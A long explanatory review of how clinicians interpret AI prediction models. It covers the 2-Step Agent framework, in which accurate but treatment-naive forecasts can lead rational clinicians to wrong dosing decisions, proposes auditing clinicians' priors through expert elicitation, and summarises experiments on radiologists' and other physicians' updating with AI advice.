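|---|---|---|
| Belief about e before (average ± standard deviation) | 1 ± 1 | 1 ± 0.1 |
| Belief about e after | 0.47 ± 0.04 | 0.60 ± 0.07 |
| Belief about m after (average) | 1.9 | −0.6 |
| Expected gain from the higher dose | 4.7 months | 6.0 months |
| Dose chosen | 10 | 20 |

C attributes almost all of the surprise to the drug. Before the forecast, a change of one standard deviation in C's estimate of e would have moved the expected forecast by 12 months, and the same change in m would have moved it by only one month. C therefore revises e and barely changes m. For D the corresponding figures are 1.2 months and one month, so D attributes part of the surprise to each. D began by thinking that past doctors gave two units more than the protocol and ends up believing that they gave slightly less.

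C also becomes very sure of the new estimate. The standard deviation for e drops from 1 to 0.04 after one forecast, because C treats the forecast as the average of 1,000 patients. But this result depends on C's belief about m. If C's prior for m had been centred on 0 instead of 2, C would have been almost as sure that e was about 0.55 and would have given the higher dose.

Both clinicians reason soundly, but neither can tell from the forecast who is right. If each unit adds 0.46 months and past patients got 12 units, C is right. The higher dose would add 4.6 months, less than the five months both clinicians require to justify the side effects, so D overtreats. If each unit adds a month and past patients got only 5.5 units, the model would also predict 9.5 months, but C's decision would deprive the patient of ten months of life.

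D's case also shows a limit of the framework. The forecast was more than four standard deviations below what D expected. Many doctors would suspect that the software was broken or that someone had typed in the wrong weight. The simulated clinician cannot suspect either, because they are certain that a correctly fitted line produced the number. They can only revise the quantities for which they have a prior.

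### Why more forecasts or better calibration may not help

In this example, a second forecast would end the disagreement. For a 100 kg patient, the model would predict about 10.0 months if the drug adds a month per unit and past doses were low, and about 8.6 months if it adds 0.46 months per unit and past doses were high. The sampling error at that weight is only a couple of days, so the clinician could tell the two apart. The predictions differ because past doctors gave heavier patients more of the drug, so the change in predicted survival with weight depends on how well the drug works. But the clinician would need to know exactly how the dose rose with weight and how weight by itself affects survival. Nyberg and colleagues leave repeated learning by the same clinician to future work.

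If past doses did not vary with the patient's characteristics, a clinician could not learn whether more treatment helps or harms, even from an unlimited number of forecasts. This was the case in the earlier calibration example, where past patients had an average outcome of x + e·m. A model that predicts x + 1 is perfectly calibrated in a hospital where e and m are both 1 and in one where both are −1, but an extra unit of treatment helps patients in the first and harms them in the second.

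Nyberg and colleagues use this pair to construct a case in which a perfectly calibrated model leads a rational clinician to harm a patient. The clinician works in the first hospital, where the treatment helps. Their prior for e is centred on the correct value of 1, with a standard deviation of 1. They give the extra unit whenever they expect it to add more than half a point, so they would give it before seeing any prediction. They are wrongly certain that past doctors gave, on average, one unit less than the protocol. A patient with x = 1 arrives, and the model correctly predicts 2.

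1. Given what the clinician believes about past doses, the prediction should equal 1 + e × (−1), or 1 − e.
2. The prediction is 2, so e must be −1.
3. The clinician concludes that the treatment does harm and withholds the extra unit.
4. The patient's expected outcome is 1, when it would have been 2 with the extra unit.

The accurate forecast led the clinician to abandon a correct belief about the treatment. The patient's outcome will not reveal the mistake, because the clinician expects patients with x = 1 who do not get the extra unit to score 1 on average, which is the true average. They would have to give someone the extra unit to discover the mistake, and they now have a reason never to do so.

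Telling the clinician the true average past dose corrects the error. With m = 1, the prediction should equal 1 + e, so a prediction of 2 implies that e is 1. The prediction now confirms the belief it previously led the clinician to abandon, and the clinician gives the extra unit.

This proof assumes a model fitted to unlimited data and a clinician with no doubt about m. The second assumption causes some of the harm. Under the same equations, a clinician whose best guess for m is equally wrong, but who allows a standard deviation of 2 around it, has an average estimate for e of about 0.7 and keeps treating. With a standard deviation of 1, the average is about 0.43, just below the threshold, so the clinician stops treating even though they think the treatment is as likely to help as not. Allowing for uncertainty about past doses therefore reduces the risk, but the clinician needs to allow for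 quite a lot of uncertainty.

### When the only doubt is about the adviser

Most Bayesian accounts of people using AI concern a different doubt, about how far to trust the system. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe a decision-maker who makes their own recommendation and then sees the AI's. The rational choice is whichever of the two has the higher expected payoff for that case. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when the two differ, and the user can rely on it too much or too little.

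This does not describe what went wrong for C or D. Both completely believe the forecast of 9.5 months but disagree about what to do. The forecast does not include a recommended dose, so they have no recommendation to follow or reject.

In *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025), the extra unknown is the reliability of an adviser that suggests actions to a software agent. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3 points, a useless adviser suggests each a third of the time, while a moderately good one suggests the best action 67% of the time and the worst 9% of the time. The agent updates its beliefs about the situation and the adviser together. As in the 2-Step Agent, a surprising message can mean either that the situation is different from what the agent thought or that the adviser is poor.

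Learning about an adviser's reliability worked well in the tests. In a game where an agent has to catch a moving opponent, the agent averaged −10.7 without suggestions. With suggestions from the least reliable of three advisers, an agent that did not model reliability scored worse, at −13.7, but one that learned how far to trust the adviser scored −8.0.

It would not have helped the clinician in the calibration example, because the model there is perfectly reliable. Someone who checked its forecasts against the results of patients treated in the usual way would find them right on average, and would trust the model more and more. The error is in what the clinician infers about the treatment, and checking the forecasts would not correct it.

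In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) define the value of information as the reduction in expected loss when someone uses it in the best possible way. It is well known that this value is never negative, since a person can always ignore the information. In their model, an AI's signal can still do harm because of how people use it. Their main example is a doctor who does not realise that the AI's recommendation already takes a test result into account, and so counts the result twice.

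The result assumes that the decision-maker chooses the best use of the prediction under the true probabilities. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in their study of radiologists, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, that a Bayesian decision-maker with correct beliefs is never worse off on average for having the AI's prediction. The 2-Step Agent still assumes Bayesian reasoning but does not assume correct beliefs. The clinician in the calibration example makes the best decision according to their own probabilities, which may be wrong, and expects the patient to be better off for it.

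A radiologist reading an X-ray wants to know whether a condition is present, and the AI's prediction is a signal about that. Whether the condition is present does not depend on what past radiologists did. A clinician choosing a dose wants to know the drug's effect, and a survival forecast is evidence about that effect only when combined with a belief about the doses past patients received. Radiologists can also misunderstand how the AI arrives at its predictions, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the errors they observe come from faulty updating or from correct updating based on such a misunderstanding. The remedies would differ, because a clinician who reasons correctly from a wrong belief about past treatment needs accurate information about that treatment, and training in probability would not help.

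## Finding and correcting the beliefs that cause harm

An accurate forecast can harm patients when the clinician reading it is wrong about past treatment, so a hospital would want to find such errors before it switches a model on. Nyberg and colleagues propose an audit with four steps:

1. Ask prospective users what they believe about past treatment, patient characteristics, outcomes and the treatment's effect, and write each person's answers down as priors.
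2. Simulate each user's decisions, and the outcomes that follow, with the model and without it.
3. Identify the users whose simulated patients do worse with the model, and the belief responsible.
4. Adapt their training to correct that belief.

The proposal is one paragraph of their discussion. They say it assumes roughly Bayesian updating and would still need to be validated for human users. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an audit of this kind.

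The simulation scores each decision against a true process, so the hospital has to know more than its clinicians do. It can count past doses in its own records or ask the developers for the counts. It has to get the drug's effect from trials, and if the trials leave that effect uncertain, it can repeat the simulation with several plausible values.

### How to ask for a prior

Expert elicitation turns a person's judgement about an unknown quantity into a probability distribution. Most published guidelines come from outside medicine, from fields such as ecology, food safety and insurance. Medical researchers use elicitation for clinical trials and health economics, to get the best estimate they can from the people who know most. An audit needs an accurate record of what the model's users believe, including their mistakes, so some of the standard advice has to change. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues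 (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA (Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate)*, recommend sending experts a dossier of evidence in advance and holding a discussion between two rounds of answers. In an audit, both would alter the beliefs the hospital is trying to measure, so it should use the answers people give before they see the evidence or discuss it.

A survey of clinicians' beliefs about a model should include ordinary users as well as volunteers, who may have stronger opinions. The doctors who championed the model would be a poor sample because they may be too optimistic about it. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) asked 740 investigators about the prospects of their own trials and found their answers too optimistic.

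The questions should be about things clinicians see in practice. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) advises against asking directly for ratios or regression coefficients. Doctors could say how long they would expect 20 similar patients to live, on average, on 10 units of the drug and on 20 units, but few could state e directly. The difference between the two averages, divided by ten, is their estimate of e. Jiang and colleagues warn that people anchor one such answer on the other, so the two are not independent.

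Elicitors can record how sure a clinician is in several ways. In the roulette method, or "chips and bins", the elicitor divides the possible values into intervals and the clinician distributes 20 chips among them, with each chip representing 5% probability. With quantile questions, the clinician gives the median, the value they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below, and then other points such as the quartiles. In the IDEA protocol, the clinician gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best estimate, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest.

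In experiments by Bojke and colleagues, chips and quantile questions were about equally good at representing people's uncertainty, with some preference for chips. According to *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations*, chips also seem to reduce overconfidence. But the elicitor chooses the range and intervals for the chips, which can influence the answer. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) describes quantile questions as less vulnerable to this.

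An audit could reach the wrong verdict if clinicians are overconfident and give too narrow a range. In the earlier calibration example, a clinician with a wrong best guess about past doses abandoned a helpful treatment if their standard deviation was 1 but kept giving it if it was 2. Bojke and colleagues report a suggestion that people who have to give a range in one step concentrate on a few possibilities, so elicitors should ask for the lower and upper bounds separately. The hospital can also rerun each clinician's simulation with wider and narrower priors to see whether the result changes.

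### What dose did past patients get?

This example uses the 2-Step Agent's hypothetical hospital, where the protocol dose for an 80 kg patient is 10 units and past doctors gave 12 on average. The elicitor asks a clinician, "Across all patients weighing about 80 kg in the years the model learned from, what was the average dose?" The clinician answers by placing 20 chips.

| Average past dose (units) | Midpoint | Chips | Probability |
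|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 10 | 9.5 | 3 | 15% |
| 10 to 11 | 10.5 | 8 | 40% |
| 11 to 12 | 11.5 | 6 | 30% |
| 12 to 13 | 12.5 | 2 | 10% |
| 13 to 14 | 13.5 | 1 | 5% |

The mean is the sum of each midpoint times its number of chips, divided by 20:

(3 × 9.5 + 8 × 10.5 + 6 × 11.5 + 2 × 12.5 + 1 × 13.5) / 20 = 11.0 units.

The variance is the average squared distance from that mean:

(3 × 1.5² + 8 × 0.5² + 6 × 0.5² + 2 × 1.5² + 1 × 2.5²) / 20 = 1.05.

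The standard deviation is the square root of this variance, about 1.0. Subtracting the protocol dose of 10 gives a prior for m with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The true m is 2, so this prior is misaligned by one unit.

The IDEA questions could lead to the same prior. If the clinician gives 9 as the lowest plausible value and 13 as the highest, and is 95% confident that the true value lies in that range, a normal distribution that fits has a standard deviation of 4 / (2 × 1.96), or 1.0. If they are only 80% confident, the standard deviation is 4 / (2 × 1.28), or 1.6.

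Bojke and colleagues warn that people asked how unsure they are about an average may instead report how much patients vary. For example, a clinician who is almost certain that the average was 11 units, but remembers individual patients who got from 9 to 13, might place the chips exactly as in the table. The elicitor can detect this mistake by asking separately how many of 20 such patients got more than 12 units.

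Jiang and colleagues also suggest telling people how many patients' worth of data their answer represents. For a belief about an average, this effective sample size is the square of the ratio between the standard deviation across patients and the standard deviation of the belief. If individual doses have a standard deviation of about one unit, a belief with a standard deviation of 1 is worth one patient, and a belief with a standard deviation of 0.1 is worth 100. Someone who has treated dozens of 80 kg patients might narrow their range after learning that it is worth only one.

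The clinician's error may not change their decision. The correct forecast for this patient is 16 months, of which the drug accounts for 12. If the clinician is very unsure how well the drug works, they will attribute those 12 months to about 11 units and conclude that each unit adds 1.1 months instead of 1. They will still choose the higher dose. This forecast would lead them to the lower dose only if they believed that past patients averaged more than 24 units. Each unit would then seem to add less than 0.5 months, and ten extra units less than the five months they require. A hospital can therefore use a simulation to avoid correcting errors that change no decisions. The simulation can also shorten the questionnaire, which would help because Jiang and colleagues allow two to six weeks for the elicitation alone, after two weeks to four months of preparation.

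Finding the belief responsible is harder when a clinician has several wrong beliefs, because the errors can cancel out. Nyberg and colleagues misalign only one belief at a time. Suppose a clinician thinks past doctors followed the 10-unit protocol when they actually gave 12 units, and also overestimates survival without the drug by two months. The clinician attributes 10 months of the forecast to 10 units, instead of 12 months to 12 units, and correctly concludes that each unit adds one month. If training corrects only the belief about past doses, the clinician will attribute the same 10 months to 12 units and conclude that each unit adds 0.83 months. The hospital should therefore simulate the effect of the planned training as well as that of the original beliefs.

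### Disagreement between clinicians

Researchers who want one distribution for a trial usually combine the individual ones. Bojke and colleagues recommend asking why people differ, then averaging their distributions with equal weights, known as linear pooling. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), the group reaches a consensus through discussion. Cooke's method gives more weight to people who do well on test questions with known answers.

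An audit should keep each clinician's distribution. Suppose past doctors exceeded the protocol by two units, but half the clinicians believe that they kept to it and the other half believe that they exceeded it by four, each with a standard deviation of 1. The pooled distribution has the correct mean, although every clinician is wrong by two units. Its standard deviation is 2.2, so someone who held the pooled belief would also be more open to correction than any of the real clinicians. *bayprior* (2026), a software package for elicitation, includes a check for such disagreement. It calculates the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which runs from 0 for distributions that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. The coefficient for these two groups is 0.14.

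### What clinicians believe about benefit and risk

Several surveys have compared clinicians' estimates with the evidence, and most found large errors. *Clinicians' Expectations of the Benefits and Harms of Treatments, Screening, and Tests* (2017), a systematic review by Hoffmann and Del Mar, covers 48 studies published up to early 2015, with 13,011 clinicians. Most participants estimated the benefit correctly for only 3 of 28 outcomes, and the harm for 9 of 69. Where the studies reported the direction of the errors, most participants overestimated the benefit for 7 of 22 outcomes and underestimated it for 2. They underestimated the harm for 20 of 58 outcomes and overestimated it for 3.

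Treadwell, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *GPs' understanding of the benefits and harms of treatments for long-term conditions*, surveyed 443 British GPs in 2018. The GPs estimated how much treatments changed the number of patients per 100 who had a particular outcome, such as a stroke. Only 10.9% of answers were within one percentage point of the evidence, and 87.7% were too high. The average error was 17.5 points, while the average true effect was 2.9 points. These GPs overestimated harms as well as benefits, which the researchers suggest may be because GPs see more of their patients' side effects.

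In *Clinician Conceptualization of the Benefits of Treatments for Individual Patients* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues asked 542 US primary care clinicians, about half of them still in training, to estimate each of four patients' risk without treatment and the chance that treatment would prevent the outcome.

| Patient and treatment | Untreated risk: median answer | Untreated risk: evidence | Chance of benefit: median answer | Chance of benefit: evidence |
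|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, warfarin to prevent stroke | 5% | 0.4–2% | 50% | 0.2–1% |
| Mild hypertension, drugs to prevent cardiovascular events | 10% | 3–12% | 30% | 0–3.3% |
| Osteoporosis, bisphosphonate to prevent hip fracture | 10% | 0.3–1% | 40% | 0.1–0.4% |
| Mildly raised cholesterol, statin to prevent cardiovascular events | 10% | 2–5% | 20% | 0.3–2% |

For warfarin, 70% of the clinicians gave a chance of benefit greater than the stroke risk they had stated, which is impossible because a drug cannot prevent more strokes than would have occurred without it. Some had probably given the relative reduction in risk, though 43% gave a figure higher than even the relative reduction supported by the evidence. Answers like these cannot serve as a prior, which is another reason to ask clinicians for the outcome with and without treatment and calculate the difference, as Jiang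 and colleagues recommend.

These beliefs were associated with reported practice. Clinicians who put warfarin's benefit near 1% said they recommended it to about 35% of similar patients, while those who put it at around 50%, the median answer, said they recommended it to about 60%. These figures are self-reported, and clinicians may come to think better of a drug because they prescribe it often, so the survey does not establish that the beliefs caused the prescribing.

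Clinicians can be much better at estimating prognosis than treatment benefit. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis* (2006), oncologists predicted how long 102 patients with incurable cancer would live. Half of the patients lived at least as long as predicted. The oncologists also estimated how soon the worst-faring tenth of similar patients would die, and 10% of the patients died sooner than that. The forecasts for individual patients were imprecise, but the oncologists' priors were close to the truth on average. An oncologist might therefore have a good prior for survival under current care but a poor one for how much of that survival a drug provides.

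### What clinicians believe about past treatment

In the 2-Step Agent, what a clinician concludes from a forecast depends on which treatments they think past patients received, and there is much less research on this belief. *Guesstimates are not good enough for determining what is happening* (Heong, Ananda and colleagues, 2010) compared seven Melbourne oncologists' estimates of how they treated advanced colorectal cancer with the records of 604 patients from the same hospitals. On average, the oncologists thought that 13.2% of patients received irinotecan, a chemotherapy drug, as part of their first treatment. The true figure was 5.9%, and the lowest estimate was 7%. They also thought that these patients stayed on it for 5 months, compared with 3.2 months in the records. Together, their estimates imply 3.5 times as many months of first-line irinotecan as the records show.

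In the 2-Step Agent, suppose a clinician overestimated the average past dose by that much, believing it was 3.5 times its true value, and relied on the forecast to judge the drug. The clinician would conclude that each unit adds 0.29 months instead of 1 and would choose the lower dose.

Heong and colleagues suggest that the oncologists were recalling clinical trials, in which patients stayed on first-line irinotecan for 5.5 to 6.5 months, rather than their own practice. The oncologists' estimates were close where practice resembled the trials and varied widely where there were no trial figures. For mitomycin C as a third treatment, estimates ranged from 0 to 80%, against a true figure of 17.4%. The letter covers seven doctors, but a hospital could check whether its own clinicians assume that past patients were treated as the literature describes.

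Staff may also misjudge how closely their own unit follows the practice they favour. Helmerhorst, Schultz and colleagues (2014), in *Self-reported attitudes versus actual practice of oxygen therapy*, surveyed 215 doctors and nurses in three Dutch intensive care units. Most chose 7 to 10 kilopascals as the acceptable range for oxygen pressure in the blood. Of 107,888 blood samples taken in the same units over the previous year, 73% were above that range. The survey question was about a patient with severe lung injury, whereas the samples came from all patients, some of whom may have had reasons to get more oxygen. Still, a clinician who assumed that past patients had usually been kept within the stated range would have been wrong.

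### Choosing a remedy

The most direct remedy is to tell clinicians how past patients were treated, which the TRIPOD+AI guideline already asks developers to report. In the 2-Step Agent's equations, this is very effective. Clinicians C and D chose opposite doses after the same forecast, but if they learned that past patients weighing 80 kg had received 12 units on average, both would choose the lower dose. This result is a calculation that assumes clinicians notice the information, believe it and use it correctly.

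Clinicians may never see a prediction model's documentation, because guidelines like TRIPOD+AI govern research papers, which clinicians seldom read. Treadwell and colleagues argue that GPs have neither the time nor the expertise to look up treatment effects in original articles, and that better information resources alone are unlikely to be enough. They were writing about drugs, but clinicians are unlikely to read a prediction model's documentation any more often. The hospital could instead put one sentence next to the forecast, such as "Past patients of this weight received 12 units on average; the protocol dose is 10."

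Training does not depend on clinicians reading anything on their own, but a general course in probability would not correct a misaligned prior. In the US survey, clinicians were given a 3% risk and a treatment that cuts it by 33%. Their median answer was that treating 100 patients would prevent two bad outcomes, close to the correct figure of one. The same clinicians overestimated the benefit many times over for realistic patients, which is another reason to doubt such courses. Changing how the numbers are presented may not be enough either. In *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, dentists who saw absolute numbers were about as willing to recommend antibiotics as those who saw the relative risk reduction.

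Training in specific facts about past doses and the drug's effect is more promising, though Bojke and colleagues call the evidence that training reduces biases such as overconfidence weak. A hospital can check its training by eliciting the same priors before and after. The equipment can be simple. In *How Does Reviewing the Evidence Change Veterinary Surgeons' Beliefs*, a study of treatments for footrot in sheep, each vet expressed a belief about the difference in cure rates by sticking 20 five-pence coins to a laminated sheet.

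To convey uncertainty, the screen could show a range for the benefit of the higher dose, for example "The higher dose adds 4.6 months if past patients received 12 units, and 10 months if they received 5.5." This would be more useful than a confidence interval around the survival forecast, which would not settle the disagreement between C and D because both believed the forecast. It is less clear whether showing the range would change decisions. In the British survey, 64.8% of GPs had low or very low confidence in their answers, but most of the answers were still too high.

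The hospital can also replace the output with predictions under intervention, which give the expected outcome for each dose. Clinicians then no longer have to infer the drug's effect from a forecast, so their beliefs about past doses stop mattering and nobody has to read about those doses. The developers make the causal assumptions instead, and errors in them would affect every user. Nyberg and colleagues have not yet extended their framework to such models, so their audit could not show which clinicians would still make mistakes. A clinician who believes that warfarin gives a patient a 50% chance of avoiding a stroke may also reject a display that puts the chance below 1%.

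If the hospital can neither find out how past patients were treated nor get a different model, it could use the forecast only for other purposes, such as care planning and psychological support, an option van Geloven and colleagues mention. This would be hard to enforce if the same clinician plans the care and chooses the dose, because they will already have seen the forecast.

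## Testing how real clinicians update

The simulated clinicians in the earlier sections apply Bayes' rule without error, and the proposed audit assumes that real clinicians come close. To test this assumption, an experimenter has to record clinicians' beliefs before and after they see a prediction and compare the change with what Bayes' rule prescribes. Most experiments do only part of this. Many record only the treatment clinicians choose, which may stay the same after a large change in belief or change after a small one.

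Doctors often misjudge probabilities even without a model. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family physicians in Istanbul estimated how likely patients were to have a disease before any test. Their median estimates were 10% for breast cancer and 5% for colorectal cancer, compared with 0.2% and 0.06% in the evidence. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, from November 2026, tested updating with medical probability problems. Of 30 physicians, 70.0% had scores that indicated misconceptions, similar to the 73.2% of students who did. All the resident physicians had such scores, compared with 52.6% of the specialists and senior physicians.

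### Radiologists and chest X-rays

The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in its August 2026 version, comes closest to the full design. The researchers had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. For each patient, the radiologists gave the probability of conditions such as airspace opacity, a cloudy area that may be fluid, pus or blood, and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The AI gave its own probabilities from the X-ray alone. The researchers took the pooled judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

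The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85, and optimally combining its predictions with theirs would have raised the AUC to 0.88. Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions moved their own probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's, but did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4.0%. The AI's predictions improved radiologists' judgement when they gave a condition a very low probability, and worsened it when they were in the middle of the range.

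A Bayesian with correct beliefs would have done better with the AI. To find out what the radiologists did differently, the researchers used a formula with two weights, b and d:

log(odds after) = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds before).

The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the AI's output is when the condition is present than when it is absent. For a Bayesian, b and d are both 1. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, which the researchers call automation neglect.

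A Bayesian also has to calculate the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction among patients whose X-rays look the same to the radiologist, because the AI and the radiologist have seen the same image. Someone who ignores this overlap counts the same shadow twice, as if it were independent evidence. This error is called correlation neglect, and the researchers call their more general version signal dependence neglect.

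The estimates of the two errors come from 68 radiologists who read the same X-rays with and without the AI, some at least two weeks apart so that they would not remember the earlier reading.

1. The probability a radiologist gave without the AI supplied the odds before, and the one they gave with it supplied the odds after.
2. A machine-learning classifier estimated the chance that the condition was present from the AI's prediction and the radiologist's unassisted answers together. Comparing this with the unassisted answer shows how much the AI really added.
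3. An alternative version ignored the radiologist's answers and compared the AI's prediction only with how common the condition was.
4. The researchers found the values of b and d that best explained the assisted answers under each version, and tested which version fitted better.

The version that ignored the overlap fitted far better, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. The radiologists therefore behaved as if the AI's reading were independent of their own and gave it about a quarter of the weight that a Bayesian would.

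To see how these errors combine, suppose a condition is present in 10% of patients, and for one patient a radiologist puts the probability at 40% and the AI puts it at 30%. Taken alone, the AI's prediction looks like evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of 3.9, because 30% is well above 10%. But suppose that, among patients whose X-rays look this suspicious, a prediction as low as 30% is more common when the condition is absent, and the correct ratio is 0.6. A Bayesian would lower the probability from 40% to 29%, while a radiologist with the estimated weights would raise it to 50%. Giving the AI full weight while ignoring the overlap would raise it to 72%, so training radiologists only to trust the AI more would make the error in this case larger.

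Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings made without the AI by comparing the AI's evidence, taken alone, with what it actually added. The table shows how the AI changed the average error, meaning the average gap between the stated probability and the correct answer. Across the whole experiment, the average error was 0.22.

| The AI's evidence, taken alone | Share of readings | Change in error, radiologists | Change in error, Bayesian |
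|---|---|---|---|
| Points the right way and is not too strong | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Points the right way but is too strong | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Points the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Weighted by their shares, the radiologists' gains and losses almost cancel out, which is why the average effect was close to zero.

The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, a hospital should assign most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. They calculated the best assignment for airspace opacity, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI alone should handle almost every case. If it costs much more, radiologists should handle about half of the cases, mostly without the AI. If radiologists updated as Bayesians, the hospital would show them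 the AI's prediction in many more cases.

This solution does not work for a treatment-naive forecast. An AI that detects airspace opacity can decide a case by itself, but a clinician with a survival forecast still has to choose the dose. The hospital could only choose which clinicians see the forecast and for which patients.

The experiment also tests only part of the mechanism in the 2-Step Agent. Radiologists were diagnosing conditions that patients either already had or did not have, so they did not have to work out what treatment past patients had received or how well it worked.

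The two errors would probably have different effects on a clinician who does have to work this out. Giving a forecast from 1,000 patients a weight of 0.26 amounts to treating it as a forecast from 260. Clinician C, who was very unsure about the drug in the earlier example, would then treat the forecast's typical error as about two days instead of one. C would still conclude that the drug adds about 0.47 months per unit and would still choose the lower dose. Correlation neglect could matter more, because a doctor who already expects a frail patient to do badly counts the frailty twice if a low forecast based on it makes them more pessimistic.

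### Choosing a treatment with a model's advice

An older experiment, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), tested what happens when the advice is wrong. In August 2019, 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician saw 17 cases, 5 without a recommendation and 12 with one. The researchers wrote the recommendations and made one in three wrong. For example, the wrong recommendation for a patient with hypertensive heart disease was venlafaxine, which guidelines advise against for such patients. Five experts had scored each drug for each patient as 0, 0.5 or 1.

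| Recommendation shown | Clinicians' average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Wrong | 0.299 |
| Wrong, with the patient features behind it | 0.262 |

Clinicians' improvement with correct recommendations was small enough to be due to chance, but their decline with wrong ones was not. They averaged a score of 0.356 on the cases with recommendations, while following every recommendation would have given 0.667. Their confidence was about the same whether the advice was right, wrong or absent. Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it.

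The experiment measured treatment choice and confidence, so it cannot show whether clinicians' opinions of a drug changed. The researchers also labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, which prevented clinicians from learning how reliable any one model was, as a doctor who uses the same tool for months could.

Doctors may be much more willing to follow a model when they know little about the treatments. Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, gave 32 physicians 12 versions of a case of multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The two possible treatments were labelled only "red" and "blue". The physicians first saw the results of a simulated randomised trial, which always favoured red. They then saw a simulated machine-learning forecast of the patient's survival and side effects on each treatment. Finally,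 they learned how well the model had performed and whether its training data included similar patients. After each step they chose a treatment and rated their confidence.

In five of the versions, the model predicted no survival benefit from red and side effects that were similar to the trial's or worse with red. The table shows how many physicians then switched to blue, before they knew anything about the model's quality.

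| Trial covered patients like this one | Predicted side effects | Switched to blue |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Similar to trial | 66% |
| Yes | Worse with red | 88% |
| No | Similar to trial | 56% |
| No | Worse with red | 72% |
| No (patient also has kidney disease) | Similar to trial | 72% |

Hussain and colleagues interpret this as automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output uncritically. Switching was not necessarily an error. A trial's results are averages across its participants, so a sound forecast of how this patient would do on each treatment would be a good reason to depart from them. But the physicians did not yet know whether the forecast was sound.

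The next step in the version with kidney disease gave stronger evidence. When the physicians learned that the model had not been trained on similar patients, their confidence fell, but only 3 of the 32 changed their choice. Returning to red was not clearly right either, since the trial had also excluded such patients. Still, in interviews some physicians dismissed the warning because the model had performed well overall, and one called it "a disclaimer and not a big deal". In a separate step, the researchers told physicians whether the model could reproduce the trial's results using ordinary records of similar patients. Most physicians became more confident when it could and less confident when it could not, but 20 of the 32 could not correctly describe the check.

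In Hussain and colleagues' study, physicians saw a forecast for each treatment, and most followed it before learning anything about how reliable it was. This is a reason for caution about replacing survival forecasts with predictions under intervention.

The psychiatrists in the antidepressant experiment hardly changed their minds, while the physicians in the myeloma experiment changed theirs a great deal. One possible reason is how much they already knew. The psychiatrists had prescribed antidepressants for a median of ten years and recognised every drug on the list. The myeloma physicians chose between two treatments identified only by colour, and 29 of the 32 were still in training. A Bayesian with a weaker prior would also change their mind more. However, the displays, diseases and participants all differed, so the comparison cannot establish that prior knowledge was the reason. Hussain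 and colleagues also note that their screen labelled the trial results "Population Level" and the forecast "Patient Level", which may have made the forecast seem more relevant.

### Forecasts that change expectations but not decisions

Oncologists may accept a survival forecast without changing their recommendations. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) showed 51 oncologists three descriptions of patients with metastatic lung cancer. The oncologists estimated each patient's life expectancy and said whether they would recommend palliative care and advance care planning, in which patients discuss their wishes for future treatment. They answered again after seeing a hypothetical algorithm's survival estimate.

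The researchers judged the estimates against an established prognostic index. Accuracy was 54.9% before the forecast and improved by an average of 20.9%. An absolute survival estimate improved accuracy by 27.4%, while one expressed only relative to a reference improved it by 2.0%, which could easily be due to chance. But recommendations for advance care planning changed by only 1.3%, and referrals to palliative care by 0.7%.

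The oncologists learned something about the patient's prognosis, but their recommendations barely changed. They may have thought that patients with metastatic lung cancer should get both services whatever their exact life expectancy. If so, their decision was reasonable, and a more accurate forecast gave them no reason to change it. The researchers did not ask about chemotherapy or how much the oncologists thought it helped, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the forecast changed their beliefs about treatment.

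*Impact of the VTE-PREDICT calculator on clinicians' decision making in fictional patients*, a randomised trial, produced a similar result for patients with blood clots in their veins. The calculator's individual risk estimates had little or no effect on how long clinicians decided to continue treatment. The researchers suggest that this may be partly because most clinicians are used to working with general recurrence rates. In addition, 10% of the participants did not find the calculator's risks credible. Yet a vast majority said that the calculator had contributed to their decisions. A hospital that surveys its staff about a new model could therefore get equally favourable answers from clinicians whose prescribing has not changed.

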